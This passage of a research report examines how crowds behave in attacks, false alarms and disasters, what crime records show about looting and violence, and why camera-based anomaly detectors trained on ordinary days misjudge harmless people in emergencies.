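| Communicating | 14 | Told others about the danger | Often up and down the tunnel to the street |
| Marshalling | 14 | Stopped people or turned them back | Against the flow, or stood in the way |
| Recruiting | 2 | Sought help from passengers or emergency services | Sometimes away and back with a helper |
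| First aid | 6 | Cared for the victim or helped those who did | Towards him, then stayed still |
| Evidence-gathering | 4 | Filmed or photographed the scene | Mostly stood watching; one man followed the attacker |

People who defended or negotiated came close to the attacker. One man stood in his way and gestured with open hands. This man and another passenger then moved backwards and forwards in step with the attacker, containing him at a short distance. Later, five people surrounded the attacker, two of them with shopping bags wound tightly in their fists. On a camera that did not show the knife clearly, this could have looked like a gang attacking one man.

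A threat classifier would also have struggled to label a passenger whom the researchers call L as either hostile or harmless. L defended others by helping to contain the attacker, but after the police arrived he apparently tried to assault the attacker, and another passenger had to hold L back.

The footage covers only one attack. It has no sound, so the researchers often inferred what people meant from their gestures. They categorized only people who seemed to be acting purposefully, and they say only a minority of those who remained gave support. The shared-identity theory would explain why strangers worked together, but silent footage can't show whether they felt like a group. Four researchers needed months to interpret 15 minutes of footage, whereas a control-room operator may have seconds to interpret a scene.

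In the United States, members of the public also stopped the attacker in 16 of 84 shootings between 2000 and 2010, according to a review cited by Drury and colleagues. Even without counting people who tried and failed, this figure is high enough that a classifier should not treat moving towards an attacker as a reliable sign of being an accomplice.

### When crowds run and there is no attack

Barr, Drury and Choudhury (2022), in *Understanding collective flight responses to (mis)perceived hostile threats in Britain 2010-2019*, counted the times people in Great Britain reacted to an attack that was not happening. They searched Nexis, a news database, for "false alarm" together with words such as "crowds", "stampede", "fled" or "panic". They limited the search to British news from 2010 to 2019 and removed near-duplicates, which left 5,146 articles. Screening reduced these to 169, and follow-up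 searches on each incident added 457 more.

The 626 articles described 126 false alarms, coincidentally the same as the number of evacuation videos. The researchers called only 26 of them "urgent", meaning that people clearly ran. The other 100 either lacked a clear description of a crowd running or had one that the researchers could not confirm, so a few may also have been urgent.

The causes of the urgent incidents included fights, fireworks, an overheating laptop, an exploding e-cigarette and a menu board that fell over. Twelve of the 26 incidents happened at transport hubs and nine at shopping centres, where surveillance cameras are common. Ten took place in 2017.

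Some of these alarms were partly right. The list includes two knife fights, a fire on a train and a car crash, so a detector that reported only that something was wrong would have been correct in those cases.

The researchers also coded 124 video clips of the urgent incidents in ten-second intervals. Some people ran, while others walked away, filmed or went to see what had happened. Pushing, trampling and similar behaviour appeared in fewer than half of the incidents, and more often in the news text than in the clips. Journalists may have exaggerated this behaviour, or the clips may have missed it because they started too late or the camera pointed the wrong way.

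Fleeing caused 19 reported injuries, 16 of them in one incident. Running from a false alarm can be much more dangerous. In Turin in June 2017, three people died and over a thousand were injured after a crowd mistook the sound of pepper spray for gunshots and ran.

Because the review relied on news coverage, it also misses incidents that nobody reported or that journalists never called a false alarm. Barr and colleagues think it greatly underestimates the number of false alarms in which nobody ran, because journalists seldom report on crowds that carry on as normal. They also excluded Northern Ireland, where hoax bomb alerts were common but the search found only one false alarm of this kind.

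### Oxford Street, November 2017

The incident with 16 injuries happened on 24 November 2017, the busiest shopping day of the year. At about 16:35, two men had an altercation on a crowded platform at Oxford Circus station in London. Some people thought they heard gunshots, and someone pressed an emergency button. After an announcement to evacuate, passengers left through eight exits into streets full of shoppers.

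Barr, Drury and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a collective false alarm*, reconstructed the next hour and a half from 59 news articles, 34 videos, 57 social media posts and other material. People ran in waves, slowing to a walk and then running again when they heard a sudden noise. Some ran towards Oxford Circus until others sent them back. The flight reached Marble Arch, 0.8 miles away. Police received about 600 reports of gunshots but found no evidence of gunfire.

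A network of cameras would have recorded people running across much of the West End, mostly far from the two men on the platform. The alarms would have shown where the fear had spread but given little help in finding its source.

The researchers also interviewed 39 people who had been there. About half (20) said the first sign of anything unusual was a crowd running, and 30 had seen or heard fear in the people around them. Only four had heard what they took to be gunshots. One woman said she turned round when she saw a large group running towards her, because she didn't know what they were running from and didn't want to find out.

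The interviews took place in 2022, more than four years later, mostly with volunteers who had responded to social media posts or a radio appeal. The team also screened out people who might find the conversation distressing. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how people interpreted what they saw than of how many ran or how frightened they were.

Researchers in the same programme ran experiments with a virtual street based on Oxford Street to test whether seeing others run makes people think they are in danger. In the first series, about 1,000 people watched a crowd either run from a possibly threatening noise or ignore it, then rated the threat and said whether they would run. In the second, about 1,200 people moved a character through the scene. The researchers varied whether there was a noise and whether the fleeing crowd belonged to the participant's own group.

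Drury and colleagues conclude that other people's urgent behaviour makes a hostile threat seem more likely, especially when the situation is ambiguous and the others belong to one's own group. The experiments, unlike the interviews, can isolate causes. But the participants knew they were in no danger of being shot, so the results are a poor guide to how many people would run in a real street.

### Why a bang can sound like a gunshot

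Barr and colleagues explain the first misreading with signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether an uncertain sign means something. Someone who hears a bang can mistakenly ignore a real gunshot or run from a falling menu board. The threshold for running depends on how likely an attack seems and how bad each mistake would be.

In an invented example, a shopper rates the harm of running for nothing at 1 and the harm of staying put in a real attack at 10,000. Running is worthwhile for her when the chance of an attack is above roughly 1 in 10,000. On an ordinary day, she might think the chance that a bang is a gunshot is 1 in 100,000 and carry on shopping. After several recent attacks, she might put it at 1 in 5,000 and run from the same noise, though she would still expect to be wrong nearly every time.

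There is some evidence that people are more likely to perceive a threat when they have terrorist attacks in mind. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which reminding people of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings made them more likely to see a figure as holding a gun instead of a harmless object. At Oxford Street, 26 of the 39 interviewees mentioned recent terrorist attacks without being asked, and one of them recalled wondering that day whether it was wise to go into London. Hindsight may have affected some of these answers.

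Over the decade, false alarms also loosely tracked terrorism. Both false alarms and deaths from terrorism in Great Britain peaked in 2017. But false alarms also rose in 2015, when France had severe attacks and Great Britain had none. They did not rise after a far-right terrorist killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. The researchers suggest that people respond most to attacks that seem aimed at people like themselves.

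That is plausible, but it rests on comparing annual totals over ten years. Journalists may also have become more interested in false alarms after a major attack, which would raise the count even if crowds behaved no differently. The experiment and the interviews are stronger evidence for a lower threshold than the annual totals.

A detector trained before a series of attacks would have no data on how people react to sudden noises afterwards. A dropped tray could make a few people turn their heads one year and send a crowd running the next, even with the same camera, in the same building, and with no attacker present either time.

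### How the police response can add to the alarm

At Oxford Circus, armed officers arrived less than a minute after the first calls and responded "as if the incident were terrorist related". Dozens more officers told people to get into shops or leave the area. Even people who had heard no gunshots had good evidence that something terrible was happening, because they could see armed police shouting orders.

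Some shops locked their doors with customers inside, while others told people to run because the police wanted the area clear. Drury and colleagues report that prominent tweets, including some from the police, were associated with larger false alarms. About half an hour into this false alarm, the singer Olly Murs tweeted from Selfridges that he could hear gunshots.

The police had to take hundreds of calls about gunfire seriously, because a slow response to a real attack could have led to more deaths. But their response became part of a loop: running led to calls, calls brought armed officers, and the officers gave more people a reason to run. An automated alarm that can also summon armed police could start or feed such a loop. The extra running would set off more alarms, which an operator might mistake for independent confirmation of the first.

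### What each behaviour would look like to a detector

The researchers coded this footage by eye and did not report how a detector would have scored it. The table below is therefore an analysis of which measurable signals the recorded behaviours would probably produce. Software can already measure some of these signals. *Train Station Pedestrian Monitoring Pilot Study Using an Artificial Intelligence Approach* describes software that uses passengers' speed and path to infer whether they are walking, standing or boarding.

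| Recorded behaviour | Likely signal | Would a speed alarm react? |
|---|---|---|
| Running away | High speed, shared direction, falling density near the danger | Yes |
| Walking out | Normal speed, shared direction, rising density at exits | No |
| Waiting, watching or filming | Almost no movement, sometimes a dense group at a barrier | No |
| Queueing or letting others pass | Low speed, high density near an exit | No |
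| Fetching belongings or going back | Reversed direction, movement against the flow | Seldom |
| Hiding in a shop or basement | A street that suddenly empties, people on the floor indoors | Only while they run for cover |
| Giving first aid | A person on the ground with others close around | No |
| Confronting or calming an attacker | Movement towards another person, very short distances | Perhaps, during a struggle |
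| Checking for danger or turning others back | Repeated changes of direction, standing in a passage | Seldom |

Most of these signals also have everyday causes. A person on the ground may have fainted, and someone who keeps changing direction may be lost. Combining signals would help somewhat, because high speed, a shared direction and a suddenly empty concourse together suggest an emergency more strongly than one fast passenger does. But all three could have appeared at Oxford Street, where there was no attack.

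The direction in which people move is especially easy to misread. People who move towards danger while everyone else leaves may stand out more than the attacker does. At Leytonstone, one passenger climbed a ticket barrier to reach the victim, and others walked down the tunnel to see whether it was safe. For part of the time, the attacker was using his payment card at a ticket gate, as an ordinary passenger would.

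A detector could still have helped there. An alert for a person on the floor, like the one TfL later tested at Willesden Green, might have drawn an operator's attention to the victim before the crowd fled, and the operator could then have seen the attack on camera.

A speed alarm would have done worse. It might have missed the first assault, when many passengers stood and watched, then gone off when people ran away. During the lull, it would probably have stopped because passengers were walking through the barriers again, even though the victim was bleeding and the attacker was just outside.

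Drury and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist John Leach that up to 15% of people in an emergency freeze or weep uncontrollably. A speed alarm would miss people frozen with fear because they are as still as people waiting for a train.

An amateur camera recorded the evacuation of the Station nightclub in Rhode Island during the 2003 fire, which killed 100 people. *Efficient Egress of Escaping Ants Stressed with Temperature*, a study of ants that also reviews footage of human disasters, describes the recording. At first only some people realised they were in danger, and they walked straight towards the exit. Within a minute, too many people were trying to use it, and after 1 minute and 35 seconds they had blocked it completely. An alarm triggered only by running could have missed both the people walking out and those trapped in the exit, who could barely move. Rising density at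 the door would have been a better warning.

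## What crime records show about looting and violence in disasters

A threat classifier needs a base rate for hostile acts. Crime records come closer to providing one than interviews or camera footage, which don't provide one at all. Police and statisticians were already counting burglaries and assaults in many places before earthquakes and hurricanes struck. Their counts give rough figures for weeks and months, but very little for the first hours, when a classifier would have the most to classify.

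The latest systematic review, *Looting and antisocial behavior after disasters* (2025), doesn't give a rate either. It narrowed 2,467 records to eight articles and sorted their findings into themes such as social capital and the role of the media. George Mason University's *Effects of Natural Disasters on Spatio-Temporal Patterns Of Crime Types* (2025), which summarizes a project meant to help US police, calls the relationship between disasters and crime "not well understood". That leaves studies of single disasters, and their results depend a good deal on what they count.

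### What each kind of record counts

Police records include an offence only if someone reported it or an officer discovered it, and an officer then wrote it down. Victim surveys collect accounts of crime from a sample of households, including crimes they didn't report to the police. Arrest counts measure police activity, so they can rise just because more officers are on patrol.

These measures differ widely even on ordinary days. *The lasting effects of natural disasters on property crime* (García Hombrados, 2019) reports that victims in Chile do not tell the police about roughly half of home burglaries and robberies, or roughly three-quarters of larcenies (thefts without force or a break-in).

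A disaster widens the gap between the crimes people commit and the crimes police record. An earthquake devastated Christchurch, New Zealand, on 22 February 2011, and for five days from that date police recorded no domestic violence. It is hard to believe that none took place. Victims may have been unable to reach the police, who were also digging people out of collapsed buildings. The same records show burglaries rising sharply just before the earthquake. This may also be an effect of how crimes are reported, since people who come home to a burgled house have to guess when the burglary happened.

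People also leave during disasters, which makes crime rates hard to calculate. Suppose a district of 10,000 people has 20 burglaries a month. After a flood, 1,000 people remain and there are 10 burglaries in a month. The count and the rate per house have halved, but the rate per resident has risen fivefold. A classifier is applied to the people on camera, so the number still present matters more than the number who used to live there, but it is usually unknown.

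### From hundreds of stops to four burglaries

The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 show how emergency rules raise arrest figures. According to the City of Santa Monica's *Burglary Arrest Information* (2025), city police stopped hundreds of people in the evacuation zones between 7 and 15 January and arrested more than 40. Ten of the arrests were for four burglaries or attempted burglaries. Everyone arrested had broken an emergency order by being in an evacuation zone, and most had also broken a curfew. More than three-quarters of the arrests were therefore for conduct that would have been legal a few weeks earlier.

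Police1, a news site for police officers, combined looting and curfew violations in its count of nearly 60 arrests. It also explains that California law defines looting as burglary in an area under a state of emergency or an evacuation order, so a break-in that would ordinarily be burglary can become looting when either is in force. On 13 January, the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office announced charges against nine people over residential burglaries (*District Attorney Announces Charges in Pacific Palisades and Altadena Looting*, 2025).

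By April, the reported figures looked much worse. The 250% in KFI AM 640's *Altadena Crime Rises 250% Due to Looting After Eaton Fire* (2025) is a rise in arrests, although the headline calls it a rise in crime. ABC7's *LASD increases security in Altadena area after burglaries spike by 450%* uses a better measure but doesn't give the counts, so burglaries could have risen from 2 to 11 or from 200 to 1,100. ABC7 adds that Pacific Palisades, where the National Guard still staffed residents-only checkpoints, did not seem to have the same problem. The checkpoints may explain the difference, but the two areas also differ in other ways.

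### Burglary after earthquakes

The best-designed study found that burglary fell after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck central and southern Chile on 27 February 2010. García Hombrados used an annual survey of more than 25,000 urban households to compare 16 municipalities near the epicentre with 19 far away, before and after the earthquake. This design, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that without the earthquake burglary would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Burglary had moved in parallel in the two groups over the previous three years, which supports the assumption.

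Before the earthquake, 7.1% of households near the epicentre reported a burglary in the past year. Afterwards, that share fell by 15 to 30% relative to the distant municipalities and stayed lower for all four years of the study. García Hombrados attributes this mainly to neighbours, who set up community alarms and exchanged phone numbers. A larger share of households far from the epicentre (32%) than near it (27%) believed the earthquake had increased crime in Chile.

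Police records for March 2010, the first full month after the earthquake, also show less home burglary near the epicentre. The difference was about 0.1 per 1,000 residents, compared with an average rate of 0.33 in January. Soldiers and a curfew probably helped. The many families who camped outside their damaged houses may also have helped, since they could keep watch. But victims may have found it harder to report a burglary that month.

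A household survey leaves out shops, where most of the looting took place. Sepúlveda and Ormeño (2014), in *Consumption smoothing vs. criminal know how*, asked municipal finance directors what happened in the week after the earthquake. Looters had broken into supermarkets in 9% of the municipalities that gave usable answers. Police reports of burglary in non-residential buildings rose 35% above the previous year's weekly average. The study's "week" runs from 27 February to 6 March, which is eight days if both dates count, so the weekly rise may be nearer 18%.

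For March as a whole, García Hombrados found no clear difference in non-residential burglary between damaged and distant municipalities. Both findings can be right if the rise lasted only a few days. Police may also record one offence when hundreds of people empty a supermarket together, while a classifier would have hundreds of people to assess.

In Christchurch, police recorded 20,423 assaults, burglaries, arsons and domestic violence offences in the two years before the earthquakes began in 2010. In the two years from July 2011, they recorded 16,664, or 18% fewer. The city's population had dropped by only about 2%, so people moving away can't explain much of the drop in offences. Slightly under half of it came from the area around Cathedral Square, where a cordon had closed the bars and shops. At least one of the four offences increased in 97 of 116 neighbourhoods, but with four offences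 counted in each, some neighbourhoods would have had an increase by chance.

After the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, burglary fell more in damaged municipalities than elsewhere, while other crimes did not change. One explanation is that damaged houses contained less worth stealing.

### Burglary after hurricanes

Unlike earthquakes, hurricanes give people time to leave. García Hombrados describes a study by Leitner and Helbich of two storms that threatened Houston in 2005. Burglary and vehicle theft rose around Hurricane Rita, when officials ordered an evacuation, and did not change around Hurricane Katrina, when they did not order one. Recorded burglaries roughly tripled after Rita. Two storms are a small sample, but empty houses explain the increase more simply than a general collapse of morals does.

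Researchers have used the New Orleans figures to support opposite conclusions. Barsky and colleagues obtained a count of 237 arrests at a temporary jail for looters by 28 September 2005, a month after Katrina. They compared this with police statistics for 2004, which average 48.7 thefts and burglaries a day, and inferred that arrests for looting and similar offences had decreased. But the 2004 figure counts offences, most of which never lead to an arrest, so the comparison can't show that arrests fell, especially in a city that had lost most of its residents and some of its record-keeping.

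Frailing and Harper (2010), in *School Kids and Oil Rigs*, used burglary as a stand-in for looting. They found significantly higher rates in the months before and after Katrina than around the hurricanes that hit New Orleans in 1947 and 1965, so part of the difference is that the city already had more burglary in 2005. Comparing the month before Katrina with the month after is more useful, and Pinkerton, a security company with an interest in the subject, cites Frailing and Harper for an increase of almost 200%. Any such rate also depends heavily on how many people the researchers assume had stayed.

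García Hombrados concludes from a review of other studies that most property crime in and around New Orleans fell in the months after Katrina, with burglary the exception, and returned to its earlier level within a year.

### Is looting a myth?

In *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings*, Quarantelli (1988) presents the older view that looting is not a problem in a typical disaster and often does not happen. He writes that when it does, outsiders take things of little value, and the looters are occasionally members of the security forces sent to prevent it. He also reports that overall crime drops below its everyday level, and that fraudulent damage claims and repair scams can be common but come later.

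Quarantelli allowed one exception. If a disaster struck a place where stealing was already common and people did little to discourage it, theft might continue at its usual high rate.

A year later, Hurricane Hugo hit St Croix in the US Virgin Islands, and mass looting followed. Quarantelli's own research centre documented it, partly by surveying every business in the main shopping centres. Quarantelli's encyclopedia entry, *Looting and antisocial behavior in disasters*, attributed it to "an extremely unusual combination of social circumstances". *Maladaptive behaviors in disasters* lists some proposed circumstances: the storm had wrecked more than 90% of homes and infrastructure, local officials were ineffective, and the island already had high crime and deep class inequality.

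In *Conflict or consensus?*, Van Brown (2019) argues that cases of disaster looting are no longer rare enough to treat as oddities, citing St Croix, New Orleans, Haiti and the 1977 New York City blackout. Van Brown likens this looting to rioting, with people who have long felt ignored taking property because they see no other way to be heard. In *Forecasting Crime During Disaster*, Van Brown (2026) compares the blackout with Katrina and proposes warning signs that include high unemployment, existing crime and unstable law enforcement.

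This argument compares two disasters chosen because crime occurred in them, so it can't show how many poor and unequal cities went through a disaster without looting. The Chilean study is a better test because most of its municipalities had no looting. Supermarket looting was more likely where poverty was high, where more people lived in towns and where bank branches had closed, but past burglary rates made no difference. Other non-residential burglary rose with past burglary rates and had little to do with poverty. Quarantelli's exception therefore fits Chile's ordinary burglars quite well but its supermarket looters badly.

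Two household surveys that Sepúlveda and Ormeño mention are also hard to reconcile with the older view. After tornadoes in Arkansas in 1952, 9% of households reported looting, and after floods in Pennsylvania in 1972, 8% did. Although some of those families may have blamed thieves for things that the wind or water had carried off, these rates are too high to call looting a myth.

The claim that looting is rare is reasonably accurate for occupied homes and for most places affected by a disaster, but it is unreliable for shops in a badly damaged, poor city with no working banks.

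### Taking water and taking televisions

Barsky and colleagues distinguish looting from what they call appropriating, which is taking someone else's property for emergency use, perhaps meaning to return it. An Amtrak police officer at the temporary jail estimated that 75% of looting cases in New Orleans involved things people needed to stay alive. An evacuee thought that 80% of looters were taking luxuries, but neither of them had counted. Officials also disagreed about the timing. The Amtrak officer said most looting happened in the first week, while a New Orleans law enforcement official said it was low then and jumped when the city reopened.

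Police officers had no agreed definition of looting either, and some ignored acts for which others made arrests. In nearby Slidell, police reported only five or six arrests for breaking into stores and taking luxury items. Officials there and in New Orleans talked about people taking necessities but did not mention arresting any of them. Arrest figures therefore partly reflect what each officer considered excusable.

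Sepúlveda and Ormeño infer from the pattern of looting that people looted out of need. The earthquake struck on the eve of payday for most workers, banks closed, and newspapers reported steep price rises. The inference is reasonable, but their data describe municipalities, so they don't show whether individual looters were hungry or were professional thieves.

Looting and taking necessities would look much alike on camera. In both cases, the footage would show a broken door, people hurrying in, and people coming out with full bags. A clear view might distinguish a television from a crate of water, but shoes or batteries could be either loot or necessities, and the footage would not show who needs a box of medicine. Some people in New Orleans shared what they had taken, but a camera at the store would not have shown this because it would have happened later and somewhere else. A designer also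 has to decide whether any of this is "hostile". Someone stealing a television is breaking the law but may be no danger to anyone nearby, and counting such people as hostile could greatly raise the base rate.

### What people reported after Katrina

In the days after Katrina, news outlets described roving gangs, mass looting and widespread violence. Mayor Ray Nagin told Oprah Winfrey that evacuees had been watching "hooligans killing people, raping people". According to A&E, many of these claims later proved exaggerated, and some were false. Reports of dozens of bodies in a freezer at the convention centre and of gunmen firing on rescue helicopters were false. *Disaster mythology*, a study of the media coverage, found that the looting reports mainly repeated second-hand accounts.

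Police did make looting arrests, and witnesses described stripped shops. Van Brown's 2026 paper reports strong evidence of theft, burglary, fraud and sexual assault during and after the storm. But the evidence did not support the reported scale of the crime or several of the most frightening stories.

Officials responded to reports of looting after Hurricane Katrina before anyone had checked them. Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski (2006), in *Metaphors Matter*, report that three days after landfall the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans suspended lifesaving operations and told emergency workers to concentrate on arresting looters. They also describe how news coverage moved from the language of civil unrest to that of urban warfare, although most people were helping one another. One evacuee told Barsky and colleagues that he had seen the news and was so afraid of looters that police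 had to force him out of his flooded apartment building.

An automated system that overestimated hostility could draw rescuers away from people who need them. Training it on news reports or arrests from a disaster in which violence was exaggerated would build in that exaggeration.

### Violence in public and at home

Evidence on violence between strangers is mixed. *Do earthquakes increase or decrease crime?* applied a difference-in-differences design to police data on Mexico's earthquakes of September 2017 and found 14% more assault and 8% more vandalism. In Christchurch, recorded assault fell. García Hombrados cites a survey which found that exposure to the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California did not make people more likely to suffer a violent or property crime over the next two months.

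The evidence for some reported increases is weaker than it looks. According to a Palgrave page on work by Frailing and Harper, murder, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary in San Juan, Puerto Rico, were higher in September 2017, when Hurricane Maria struck, than a year later. Without figures from before the storm, the difference could equally mean that crime fell afterwards.

Domestic violence rises more consistently. *Natural disasters, violence and crime* (2018) found a substantial increase after Chile's 2017 wildfires but no such pattern for other violent crime or property crime. In Christchurch, domestic violence was the only one of the four offences to increase, from under 2% of the total to just under 4%. Van Brown's 2026 paper cites 50% increases in calls for help after Hurricane Andrew and in requests for restraining orders in Santa Cruz after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake.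 Crowded temporary housing may contribute to the violence, but it also allows more people to witness and report it.

Reviews are more cautious. London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Disasters caused by natural hazards linked to increase in triggers for violence* (2021) summarises a global review, which concluded that disasters may increase the triggers for violence against women and girls. Cerna-Turoff, Fischer and colleagues (2019) pooled the available studies in *Violence against children and natural disasters* and could not confidently conclude that violence against children rises. Most of this violence takes place indoors among people who know each other, so even a large increase would barely change the share of hostile people on a station concourse.

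### The range for each offence

The table lists the changes that the records support and marks the weaker figures. For Chile, the percentages for larceny and robbery are the estimated fall in each crime divided by its rate before the earthquake.

| Offence | Following days and weeks | Following months and years |
|---|---|---|
| Home burglary | About 30% lower in Chile; roughly tripled in Houston around Rita and, on weak evidence, in New Orleans | 15–30% lower in Chile; up 450% in Altadena, with no count given |
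| Burglary of shops and other non-residential buildings | 18–35% higher in Chile | About a fifth lower in Chile |
| Larceny | Lower in Chile | About a quarter lower in Chile |
| Robbery | Slightly lower in Chile | About a quarter lower in Chile's victim survey; police records less clear |
| Assault | No usable figure | Lower in Christchurch; 14% higher in Mexico |
| Domestic violence | No usable figure | Usually higher, by around 50% in a few places |

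The studies report increases in murder and sexual assault in some places but give no rate that would apply to another disaster. Most of the other figures describe a change in recorded offences, so turning them into a base rate requires a local figure for ordinary days and an estimate of how many people are present. None of the studies measures what share of the people at the scene took part in looting. They also give no usable rate for any offence in the first few hours, or for deliberate attacks on a crowd that is already fleeing.

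## Why data from ordinary days cannot settle what crisis behaviour means

Crime records don't show what share of a fleeing crowd is hostile, and more footage of ordinary days wouldn't either. An anomaly score measures how improbable an observation would be on an ordinary day. To judge whether someone is a threat during a disaster, an operator needs to know how common that person's behaviour is among harmless people in the disaster and among attackers, and data from ordinary days contain almost nothing about either.

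### The limits of a 1% threshold

Suppose a detector uses ordinary data to estimate the probability *p(x)* of each observation *x*. A simple anomaly score is −log *p(x)*, which rises as *x* becomes less probable. An engineer then sets the threshold so that only 1% of ordinary observations score above it. Many real detectors use a distance or a reconstruction error as the score, but the reasoning is the same.

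In a disaster, any share of harmless people, from none to all, could score above that threshold. A larger sample of ordinary days would make the 1% figure more precise but would not narrow that range.

Suppose that on ordinary days, people cross a station concourse at an average of 1.3 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. If their speeds follow a bell curve, the fastest 1% exceed about 1.77 m/s (1.3 + 2.33 × 0.2), so the engineer sets the threshold there. After an explosion, the people who run average 2.5 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s. The threshold is now about 1.8 standard deviations below the runners' average. If their speeds also follow a bell curve, about 97% of them exceed it, compared with 1% of people on an ordinary day.

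Not everyone runs in a crisis. Suppose the software cuts the footage into windows that each follow one person for a few seconds, and that 30% of the harmless windows show running while the rest show ordinary walking. If the software flags 97% of the harmless running windows and 1% of the walking ones, it raises an alarm on 0.30 × 0.97 + 0.70 × 0.01, or about 30%, of all harmless windows. The false positive rate has risen thirtyfold with the same camera, software and threshold.

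The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that 30% of people run. If 22% of the windows showed running, matching the share of passengers who ran at Tower Hill, the false positive rate would be about 22%.

The engineer could raise the threshold. The table shows results for the original threshold, one set five standard deviations above the ordinary average (the rule the maritime detector used), and one high enough to bring false alarms in the emergency back down to 1%.

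| Threshold | Harmless windows that raise an alarm on an ordinary day | Harmless windows that raise an alarm in the emergency | Attackers' windows that raise an alarm, if attackers run like everyone else who runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.77 m/s | 1% | 30% | 97% |
| 2.30 m/s | About 1 in 3.5 million | 21% | 69% |
| 3.23 m/s | Practically none | 1% | 3% |

Even the strict five-standard-deviation rule raises alarms on a fifth of harmless windows. The highest threshold prevents these false alarms, but it misses nearly every attacker who runs at the same speed as the crowd.

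Someone the detector flags could even be less likely to be an attacker than someone it ignores. The attacker at Leytonstone walked behind his victim and later walked through a ticket gate. If attackers walk at ordinary speed, about 1% of their windows raise an alarm, compared with 30% of windows from harmless people.

Real detectors measure more than speed, and the extra measurements would help if at least one of them differed between hostile and harmless people during the emergency. Ordinary footage can't show which measurement that is. Harmless people also look different to the detector in an emergency, which makes the problem worse than a prior shift, where only the base rates change.

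### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

Part of the trouble is that a speed threshold treats each observation on its own. Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026), who work on monitoring industrial compressors, use a common division of anomalies into three types. The station examples here are additions:

- **Point anomalies** are single observations far from what is expected, such as a motorcycle crossing the concourse.
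- **Contextual anomalies**, such as running through a concourse, depend on the setting.
- **Collective anomalies** are series of observations that are abnormal only when taken together. One person standing at a barrier is ordinary, but four hundred people who hardly move for ten minutes may be in a crush.

Most of what people do in disasters is unusual in one of the last two ways, whether or not the data come from cameras. *Catching Every Ripple* (2026), on detectors for live data, gives the example of large payments, which are typical in the holiday season and anomalous at other times. The same score can therefore indicate normal behaviour in one period and an anomaly in another. A motel bill on the night of an evacuation order is a similar case, but the bank doesn't know in advance when evacuations will happen, as it does with holidays.

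Context is much easier to handle when it repeats. A compressor's vibrations jump at the same point in every cycle, and a plain detector flags those jumps. Witulska and colleagues' method, PeriodicCALM, learns an acceptable range for each point in the cycle and cancels any alarm that falls inside it. Precision rose from 9.4% to 97.4% in the most extreme of their simulated cases, and in nearly all the simulated cases the method caught as many true anomalies as before.

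A station has cycles too, and software could use the same method to learn that people run for the last train. But the user has to supply the length of the cycle, and Witulska and colleagues recommend at least three complete cycles of training data. A station can provide three ordinary weeks, but explosions don't recur on a cycle, so the software can't learn this way how crowds react to them.

### When two situations look the same to a detector

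*Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* includes a proof that some detectors can't handle context, however well engineers tune them. In its example, a person running is normal on a running track but abnormal on a highway.

A detector of this kind works in two stages. A network converts the picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a decision rule converts those numbers into "normal" or "abnormal". The proof then goes as follows:

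1. Take two pictures of the same runner, one on a track and one on a highway. Their correct labels are opposite.
2. Suppose the network converts both pictures into the same list of numbers.
3. The decision rule receives only that list, so it gives both pictures the same label.
4. The correct labels differ, so at least one of the two answers is wrong.

If the network φ gives the same output for two pictures x and x′, then ψ(φ(x)) = ψ(φ(x′)) for any decision rule ψ. Using a bigger model or a better threshold for ψ makes no difference, because the network has already discarded the information that would distinguish the pictures.

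The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the second step. Experiments have to show whether real networks merge such pictures, and these networks seldom produce exactly identical lists. According to the paper, CLIP, a widely used network that matches images with text, produces *nearly* identical lists because its training rewards recognising the subject more than the setting. A sensitive enough decision rule might still separate such lists, so the proof alone doesn't rule out using CLIP.

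The experiments give the argument some support. On 1,026 real photographs, 547 of them normal, unmodified CLIP scored 41.2 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A score below chance does not quite fit the paper's explanation, because CLIP should have scored about 50 if it had discarded the context completely. Reversing its answers would have given 58.8, so some information about context apparently survived, and the scoring method used it backwards.

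The paper's model, CC-CLIP, builds on CLIP but represents the subject, the setting and the whole scene separately before combining them. It scored 80.2, while versions with only one of the three representations scored between 59 and 63. Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model, scored 73.1 without training for the task, so a purpose-built design helps, but other models can also take context into account.

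### What would break the impossibility

A detector can tell the two situations apart if it receives information that differs between them before it decides. The runner's photograph shows the track or the highway, so a better representation of the image is enough. In a station, footage of a crowd running from a fire around the corner could be identical to footage of a crowd running from a false alarm. No image network can separate identical images, but a signal from the fire alarm, a microphone, a second camera or a phone call from staff could distinguish the two events.

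To handle this case, a detector needs a reliable signal that a fire has started, but it also needs some basis for deciding what harmless and hostile people look like during a fire. CC-CLIP learned from about 23,000 synthetic images that included both normal and abnormal combinations of subject and setting, and a station has no equivalent for emergencies.

Intent is even harder to determine, because two people can do the same thing in the same place for different reasons. A system could avoid the contradiction in the proof by reporting a probability instead of a label, but it would need a base rate to calculate one.

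CC-CLIP also assumes that each picture has one dominant subject. The paper leaves open how to handle scenes in which several subjects interact, and a disaster crowd is one such scene.

### Why new normal behaviour first looks like an anomaly

One remedy is to let the detector keep learning, so that it treats running as normal once everyone is running. Engineers call a change in what is normal "drift". The recent experiments on drift used data from sources such as computer servers, satellites, highways, weather stations and census records, and none used disaster crowds. They are still relevant because the problem is the same in both cases, which is to tell a new normal from an anomaly.

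When a change begins, the detector has only a few observations that differ from the old pattern. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MORA* that drift and true anomalies look the same at this stage, because both depart from what the detector has learned. Their method tries to separate them by rebuilding the latest short stretch of data twice, once from that stretch alone and once from a longer stretch leading up to it. If the longer stretch makes the rebuilding more accurate, the method subtracts part of the improvement from the anomaly score. Otherwise, it leaves the score unchanged.

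MORA had the best average rank among more than 20 methods on four collections of data from servers, software and satellites. Mou and colleagues compared each method's F1 at its best threshold. F1 combines precision and detection rate, and reaches 100 only if both are perfect. It is less clear how much the longer history contributed to MORA's success. Removing it lowered F1 from 70.0 to 67.2 on the server data, but by only 0.03 points on the collection where the test data differed most from the training data.

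A longer history probably helps most when a change builds up gradually or resembles earlier changes. Before an explosion, the longer history is just several minutes of commuters walking, which can't explain why everyone then starts to run.

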